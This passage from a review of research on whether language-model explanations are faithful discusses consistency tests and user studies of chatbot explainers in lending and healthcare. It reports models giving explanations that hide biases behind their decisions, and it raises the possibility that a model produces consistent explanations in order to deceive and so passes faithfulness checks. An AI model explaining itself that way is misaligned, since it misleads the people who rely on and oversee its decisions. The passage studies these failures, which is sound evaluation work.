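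Newer work has applied a similar idea to decisions like the one about the applicant. Siegel and colleagues report that researchers gave eight leading models pairs of cases in hiring, lending and university admissions, and found biases that the models' explanations did not mention. These biases involved race, sex and religion, as well as fluency in Spanish and how formally the person wrote.

### What each test needs

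| Test | Access and effort | What a pass shows | How an unfaithful explanation can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Text only | The explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer | It repeats the whole input |
| Removal | Text only, and a model willing to answer "unknown" | The model cannot answer without the words it listed | It lists many words that did not matter |
| CC-SHAP | Probabilities of output words, and many runs | The same parts of the input influenced the answer and the explanation | An influence shapes the wording but goes unmentioned |
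| Concept effects | Text only, but dozens of answers to each version and a second model to write the versions | Explanations tend to cite the facts with the largest effects | It omits one influential fact and cites others |

A bank that rents a closed model can run all of these tests except perhaps CC-SHAP, which needs probabilities that many online services don't provide. CC-SHAP also took about four minutes per example on the models Parcalabescu and Frank used. None of the tests uses the model's activations.

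### Whether the tests agree

Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and six or seven other tests, depending on the task, on the same models and examples. For Llama 2 7B on a task about how two sentences relate, 65% of explanations passed the insertion test, but 1% passed a hint test. On the same task, GPT-2 hardly ever changed its answer when the researchers altered the text, so three tests classed none of its explanations as faithful and two classed all of them as faithful.

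Some disagreement between the tests is reasonable, because the insertion test examines explanations that a model writes after answering, while the hint test examines reasoning that comes before the answer. CC-SHAP agreed with the insertion test more often than with any other test. Still, if two banks each ran only one test and chose different ones, they could easily reach opposite conclusions.

Tests give conflicting results on whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that larger ones did better on every measure in the study. Kalyvas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's size and its success at reversing its own answers. But Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend, and Mayne and colleagues found little improvement with size beyond fairly small models. In Matton and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 had the highest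 scores.

Checking which tests are right requires a model whose reasons are already known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to create such models by changing facts that a model relies on, usually through its prompt. One version is set up to treat Rihanna as a researcher, and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked if she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, she is a researcher" is therefore faithful only to the first version. A good test should give the faithful explanation a higher score.

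No test reliably scored the faithful explanation higher. On these factual questions, CC-SHAP did so in 54% to 55% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The insertion test never did so on any task, but that result overstates how badly it performed. Both explanations were written in advance and neither would normally mention an inserted word, so the test gave both the same verdict, and Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures. They also found that tests did better when they measured changes in probability instead of giving a pass or fail.

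Their evidence is limited because the main experiments used models with only 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, and some of the changes to facts did not work, particularly on a task about capital cities. But even on the factual questions, where the changes worked best, CC-SHAP did barely better than guessing. This is a good reason to doubt that a high score on one of these tests means an explanation is trustworthy.

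### The objection that these tests measure only consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all such tests, including their own, measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together. A model might produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes whose outputs happen to be consistent. It might also have learned to give consistent explanations in order to deceive. They therefore consider consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, which they think nobody can establish without looking inside the model.

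They are right about passed tests, as the loopholes in the table show, but their objection is weaker against failed ones. If changing the candidates' sexes repeatedly reverses GPT-3.5's choice, sex is one of the causes of that choice. An explanation that never mentions sex is then incomplete, whatever the activations show. A bank can therefore learn more from a failed concept test than from a passed one.

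Using the model's probabilities does not seem to bring the insertion test much closer to the model's workings either. Siegel and colleagues compared a version of the test that uses them with one that uses only the model's text. The text-only scores accounted for 92% of the variation in the other version's scores, so a tester who has only the text loses little information.

### Better models and varying answers

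Mayne and colleagues object that tests built on induced errors become less informative as models improve. If a model no longer follows bad hints or reacts to irrelevant words, researchers have no changed answers to examine. Their own measure, NSG, avoids this problem by measuring whether explanations help predict answers to ordinary cases. Hint tests are still usable for now, since all thirty models in the Redwood replication followed some wrong hints. The objection applies less to the concept test, which doesn't depend on the model making mistakes. For example, a good lending model should change its answer when an applicant's debt ratio doubles.

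Herrewijnen and colleagues raise a more general objection in their 2026 position paper. They argue that tests which change the input rely on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, and that language models violate all three.

One assumption is that two models give the same answers only if they reason in the same way. Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single pair of answers proves little. If the bank's model refuses a particular application 60% of the time, two runs on the identical text will disagree 48% of the time. A tester who inserted a word between those runs might conclude that the word caused a change that happened by chance. Testers can guard against this by running each version many times, as Matton and colleagues did. Cheah and colleagues had the model choose the most likely word at every step, which removes most of the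 randomness but hides how close the decision was.

The tests also assume that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs, but removing a comma can change a model's answer. Some inserted words may therefore change the answer only because they disturb the text. A tester could estimate this effect by making harmless edits of about the same size and counting how often the answer changes. An insertion would count as influential only if it changed the answer clearly more often than the harmless edits did.

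The remaining assumption is that each part of the input contributes independently. The applicant's debt ratio and short credit history violate this assumption because they have a joint effect. Testers can partly address this by changing several facts at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Matton and colleagues' method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, so they suggest changing several concepts together as future work.

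These remedies make testing slower. If the bank varied five facts, with three alternative values for each and 50 answers per version, it would need 800 answers to test the explanation of one refusal, including 50 for the original application. It could reasonably do this for a sample of refusals before adopting a model, but it would be impractical for every applicant.

Herrewijnen and colleagues would also judge explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make better decisions and take useful steps. This is a sensible addition, because a faithful explanation can be too technical to use. Explanations still need to be tested for faithfulness, though, and Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. If the bank's model refused the applicant because of the loan officer's note, advice to pay off her debts would be clear and practical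 but would not help her get the loan.

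## Whether people who ask questions understand the model better

Every side in this debate assumes that people benefit from being able to ask questions. Tests of faithfulness cannot show this, because the applicant could get an accurate answer about her debt ratio and still misunderstand the scorer. The TalkToModel study mostly measured how well people could look up results. Other studies have tested what people can do after a conversation, or whether the conversation helps them notice when a model is wrong.

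### Fifteen minutes with an expert

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) tested conversation under very favourable conditions. The 120 participants were students or staff at a university. Half discussed an explanation with what they believed was a chatbot, though a human expert was typing the replies. The other half read the same explanation alone for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation.

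The explanations were of three image classifiers of different quality. All three gave the same label to each of five pictures, and participants saw which parts of the picture each classifier had relied on. They used this to judge which classifier would do best on new pictures. For example, a classifier that recognised a Siamese cat by its head and body was a better choice than one that also relied on the background. Some participants saw explanations from LIME, and others saw explanations from Grad-CAM, which uses a heatmap over the picture to mark the areas that mattered most.

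| Method | Activity | Right choices, before | Right choices, after | Self-rated understanding (1–7), before | Self-rated understanding (1–7), after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Conversation | 38% | 53% | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| LIME | Reading | 37% | 40% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Grad-CAM | Conversation | 82% | 92% | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM | Reading | 81% | 79% | 4.1 | 4.4 |

The conversations clearly helped, whereas reading alone made little difference. But people who had discussed LIME still picked the wrong classifier almost half the time, even though they rated their understanding well above the middle of the scale.

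Trust in the explanation method also rose by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after a conversation. This trust was reasonable here because Zhang and colleagues had chosen pictures for which the better classifier had the more sensible explanation. They did not test whether a conversation would make people trust misleading explanations.

The participants asked 397 questions, of which only 16 were about how to read the picture. Most were more basic, such as what a deep-learning model is or how the explanation method works. Several people thought the heatmap showed real heat and wondered how a photograph could record an animal's temperature. The researchers often failed to anticipate such questions, which is a good argument for letting people ask instead of trying to write a better explanation in advance. However, the reading group had only the short descriptions on the page, not a fuller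 written explanation, so some of the gain may have come from the extra information rather than from being able to ask for it.

### Trusting the model when it is wrong

A loan officer who understands a model should be better at noticing its mistakes. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people, who each judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone whether an applicant was creditworthy, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers chose the applications so that the model was right about seven of the ten.

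A control group saw only the prediction. The others could also consult five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and re-runs with changed inputs, through one of four interfaces:

- a dashboard with a tab for each kind of explanation
- a chatbot with buttons for a fixed set of questions
- the same chatbot with added remarks on the three inputs that the person had relied on
- a chatbot based on GPT-4 that accepted any question.

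People rely on a model appropriately when they switch to its answer if it is right and keep their own if it is wrong. The table gives the average share of cases in which people did each, counting only cases where they initially disagreed with the model.

| Interface | Final accuracy | Switched when the model was right | Kept their answer when the model was wrong | Match with the model's main inputs |
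|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 35% | 57% | not compared |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | better than with GPT-4 |
| Button chatbot | 67% | 60% | 23% | better than with GPT-4 |
| Button chatbot with remarks | 64% | 52% | 26% | better than with GPT-4 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% | worst of the four |

People with explanations gave up correct answers much more often, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. Every group averaged below 70%, so a person who copied the model's answers would have scored higher than any group's average.

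Most of this over-reliance appeared with the dashboard, which involved no conversation. The two button chatbots did not differ significantly from the dashboard, but people with the GPT-4 chatbot kept a correct answer only 11% of the time. That figure needs some caution because the model was wrong about only three applications, so each person had at most three chances to resist it. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up. Its members spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 in the control group, so tiredness may have contributed. Some of them asked the chatbot whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy, which the button chatbots did not allow, and its opinion may have added to the pressure to agree.

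The paper's tests do not support its abstract's claim that conversation improved understanding. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the button chatbots. The objective measure, in the last column, compared the three inputs a person had relied on with the inputs that had the largest SHAP values. This measures understanding poorly, because someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would score low.

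He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something in more detail than they do. In support of this, people who found the explanations more useful were less likely to keep a correct answer (a correlation of −0.30). But people inclined to trust machines may simply be more likely both to find the explanations useful and to give up a correct answer.

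The loan applicant can similarly accept the refusal or challenge it. If a smooth conversation makes her less inclined to challenge it, nobody may notice that the bank broke its own rule about her rent receipts.

### More confidence from the wrong explanation

Lukassen and colleagues tested directly whether written explanations raise confidence without improving judgement. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations and also acted as the readers, in place of people. These simulated readers could not ask follow-up questions. The results are therefore only weak evidence of how an applicant might react.

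Explanations did not significantly improve readers' accuracy in any of five experiments, in which readers made 2,730 judgements about forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. In one experiment, readers estimated how far off a forecast was. They were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the correct explanation, and 45.8% with one written for a different week. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the correct one, and 3.90 with the one for a different week.

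Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever the text said. The evidence is fairly weak. The increases were small, and the one for the wrong explanation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The wrong explanation, written for another week's forecast, was also still a sensible text about electricity, and they did not test empty or meaningless text.

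The readers in these comparisons always had the SHAP values that the explanation put into words, which makes the lack of any gain in accuracy less surprising. A language model can easily read a table of these values, but a person who can't might get more from the prose.

Explanations did the clearest harm when the inputs were faulty. The researchers altered the past figures so that consumption looked low in cold weeks and high in warm ones, then asked readers whether each forecast was reliable. Readers recognised 30% of the unreliable forecasts without explanations and 15% with them, because the explanations described the altered figures as if they made sense. Similarly, if a bank employee had mistyped the applicant's debts, a fluent account of how those debts raised her risk could make the error harder to notice.

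### Mistaking the chatbot for the predictor

People can also misunderstand which system made the prediction. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a dashboard with the Explainability Assistant, the tool-calling chatbot that Krjutškov and colleagues had built earlier. Both used the same methods to explain the same decision tree, which predicts heart disease. The researchers recruited ten people but excluded five because their answers showed signs of AI assistance or other improper participation. That left only five, with backgrounds in fields such as medicine, radiotherapy and public health.

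When the questionnaire asked what the predictive model was, one of the five participants answered "gemini 3.1 flash lite", the language model that interpreted their questions. That model made no predictions and did not receive the results, which a program displayed in fixed templates. Someone who confuses the two models may judge the predictor by how well the chatbot writes. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study were similarly confused, and asked whether the classifier used LIME, a method for explaining predictions, to identify the pictures. A bank could reduce the risk by stating in each reply that a separate scoring model made the decision.

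The chatbot seemed to prevent a different mistake. When asked which input had counted most for a particular patient, four of the five chatbot users gave the input with the largest attribution for that patient. The chatbot had answered about the patient they named. When the same five people used the dashboard to answer the question about another patient, they all gave the input that mattered most to the model overall. The dashboard showed both rankings side by side, and two people wrote that they weren't sure which to use.

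The participants rated the chatbot's explanations as clearer, by a median of two points on a five-point scale, but trusted the two interfaces equally. All three participants interviewed afterward wanted a tool that combined both interfaces.

### Conclusions that an explanation cannot support

People can read too much into a correct explanation of a decision even when they know which model made it. *Explanation Navigator* describes interviews with nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. They considered the case of Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit. A neural network had scored him 31 out of 100, and he needed 50.

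The participants saw three explanations of the score, one at a time: SHAP attributions, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves. With each one, they said which inputs had mattered most, whether a certain input had helped or harmed the score, what would happen if that input increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50. None of the explanations had enough information to answer all four questions.

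The participants generally understood what each explanation showed. When an explanation did not contain the answer, they seldom noticed and usually inferred one from their own assumptions.

| Explanation | Unsupported assumption | Participants who made it |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP attributions | The sign and size of an attribution show what would happen if the input changed | 4 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | The inputs that Alex would have to change are the ones that mattered most to his score | 7 of 9 |
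| ICE curves | The shape or steepness of a curve shows how much the input mattered to his score | 9 of 9 |
| ICE curves | Other applicants' scores would respond in the same way | 9 of 9 |

One person noted that three inputs had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". This could be bad advice, because one of the network's inputs was the percentage of available credit that Alex had already used. If that input had lowered his score, the percentage was probably too high, and borrowing more would lower the score further. The loan applicant would make a related mistake if she read her debt ratio's attribution of 0.30 as the effect of changing the ratio.

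The researchers call these explanations "leaky", borrowing a term from software design. An explanation hides details of how a program produced it, and readers need those details to know which conclusions they can validly draw beyond what it shows. For example, one applicant's ICE curve doesn't show that another applicant's curve may slope the other way.

They may have been slightly too strict about the ICE curves. If a reader knows a reference applicant's values, the curves show how much Alex's score would change if he had any one of those values, which is a fair measure of what mattered. But the participants judged the curves by their shape. One picked the rate of on-time payments because its curve was the steepest, without considering how far Alex's own rate was from anyone else's.

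### When a correct answer leaves the mistake in place

The participants next saw all three explanations side by side. Together, the explanations answered every question, but seeing them did not reliably correct the participants' mistakes. Many kept relying on the explanation they found easiest. One person had ranked the inputs using the ICE curves, found that the attributions seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves were a valid way to rank inputs. Another said that the increases and decreases in the attribution chart made no sense, and went back to the curves.

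The participants then asked a chatbot their questions, and it chose a suitable explanation for each one, as most systems descended from TalkToModel do. One participant asked about a counterfactual and read the attributions the chatbot supplied, but still believed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot gave the right information but did not mention that the counterfactual could not rank inputs by importance. Nine interviews are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they give a plausible reason why a grounded answer can fail to help.

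Research on learning has found that students give up a misconception more readily when a text names it, explains why it is wrong and gives the correct account than when it gives only the correct account. The researchers built a chatbot, also called Explanation Navigator, that applies this method to explanations.

1. GPT-5.1 works out what the user wants to know.
2. It compares this with notes that the researchers wrote about the explanation on the screen, covering its purpose, how a program produces it, and what nobody can conclude from it.
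3. If the explanation cannot answer the question, the chatbot tells the user why.
4. A program then runs a method that can answer it, and the chatbot explains why this method is suitable.

Suppose the user is looking at an ICE curve and asks which input mattered most. The chatbot replies that the curve shows how the score changes when one input varies and the others stay fixed, not how much that input contributed to the current score. It then displays the SHAP attributions and keeps the curve on the screen so the user can compare the two.

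### Testing people after the chatbot has gone

The researchers tested this remedy online with 316 people, who saw either SHAP attributions or ICE curves. One group had only the explanation and a brief note about it. Another used a version of the chatbot that stopped after the third step, and the last used the full version. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

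Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without using the chatbot. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Explanation | Help beforehand | All questions correct | Unanswerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP attributions | None | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| SHAP attributions | Why it cannot answer | 61.5% | 49.7% |
| SHAP attributions | Why, and one that can | 76.0% | 65.7% |
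| ICE curves | None | 40.1% | 16.4% |
| ICE curves | Why it cannot answer | 49.2% | 34.3% |
| ICE curves | Why, and one that can | 72.0% | 60.6% |

These are large gains, and people kept them when they could no longer ask. (Two of the overall figures for attributions do not fit the separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, which imply 44.3% instead of 49.3% and 71.6% instead of 76.0%. The gain is about 27 percentage points either way.)

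Some of the gain may come from learning to answer "cannot tell". Someone who gave that answer every time would score 60%, more than the average person without help. People got plenty of practice with the chatbots, because about 78% of their questions went beyond the explanation on the screen. Both chatbot groups were also instructed to find out what the explanation could and could not show.

Two results suggest that people learned more than just to be cautious. First, accuracy on the answerable questions also rose with the full chatbot, from 67.6% to 80.4% for attributions and by 13.4 percentage points for ICE curves. People who had only become more cautious should have done worse on these questions. Second, both chatbot groups had the same instructions, but the group with the full version did much better on the unanswerable questions. The researchers think that seeing a second explanation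 makes the limits of the first one clearer.

The online study had no group whose chatbot gave a better explanation without also pointing out the limits of the first. The claim that people need both therefore depends partly on the nine interviews. The study also doesn't show whether a written page about those limits would have worked as well as a chatbot. In addition, the people without a chatbot spent about a third less time on the study.

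People who used the shorter version with SHAP attributions, and so heard only about limits, rated the explanation as less detailed than people without a chatbot did. The full version removed this effect, but it is more likely to go wrong because it has to choose another method. When the researchers checked 100 questions by hand, it had chosen a suitable tool for 83.

The test mainly measured whether people understood the explanation. They did not have to predict the network's scores for new applicants, so the test gives only indirect evidence that they understood the network better. Avoiding a false conclusion can still be valuable to a refused applicant.

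Suppose an applicant subtracts her debt ratio's attribution from her risk and asks whether the result is the risk she would have had with the reference applicant's ratio. An ordinary assistant would run the scorer again and give her the correct figure, but she might still think that subtracting attributions is roughly the right method. A better assistant would first tell her that the method is wrong, then give her the figure. She would then have less reason to try the same thing with her credit history, where subtraction would give a risk of 0.50 but the scorer gives 0.40.
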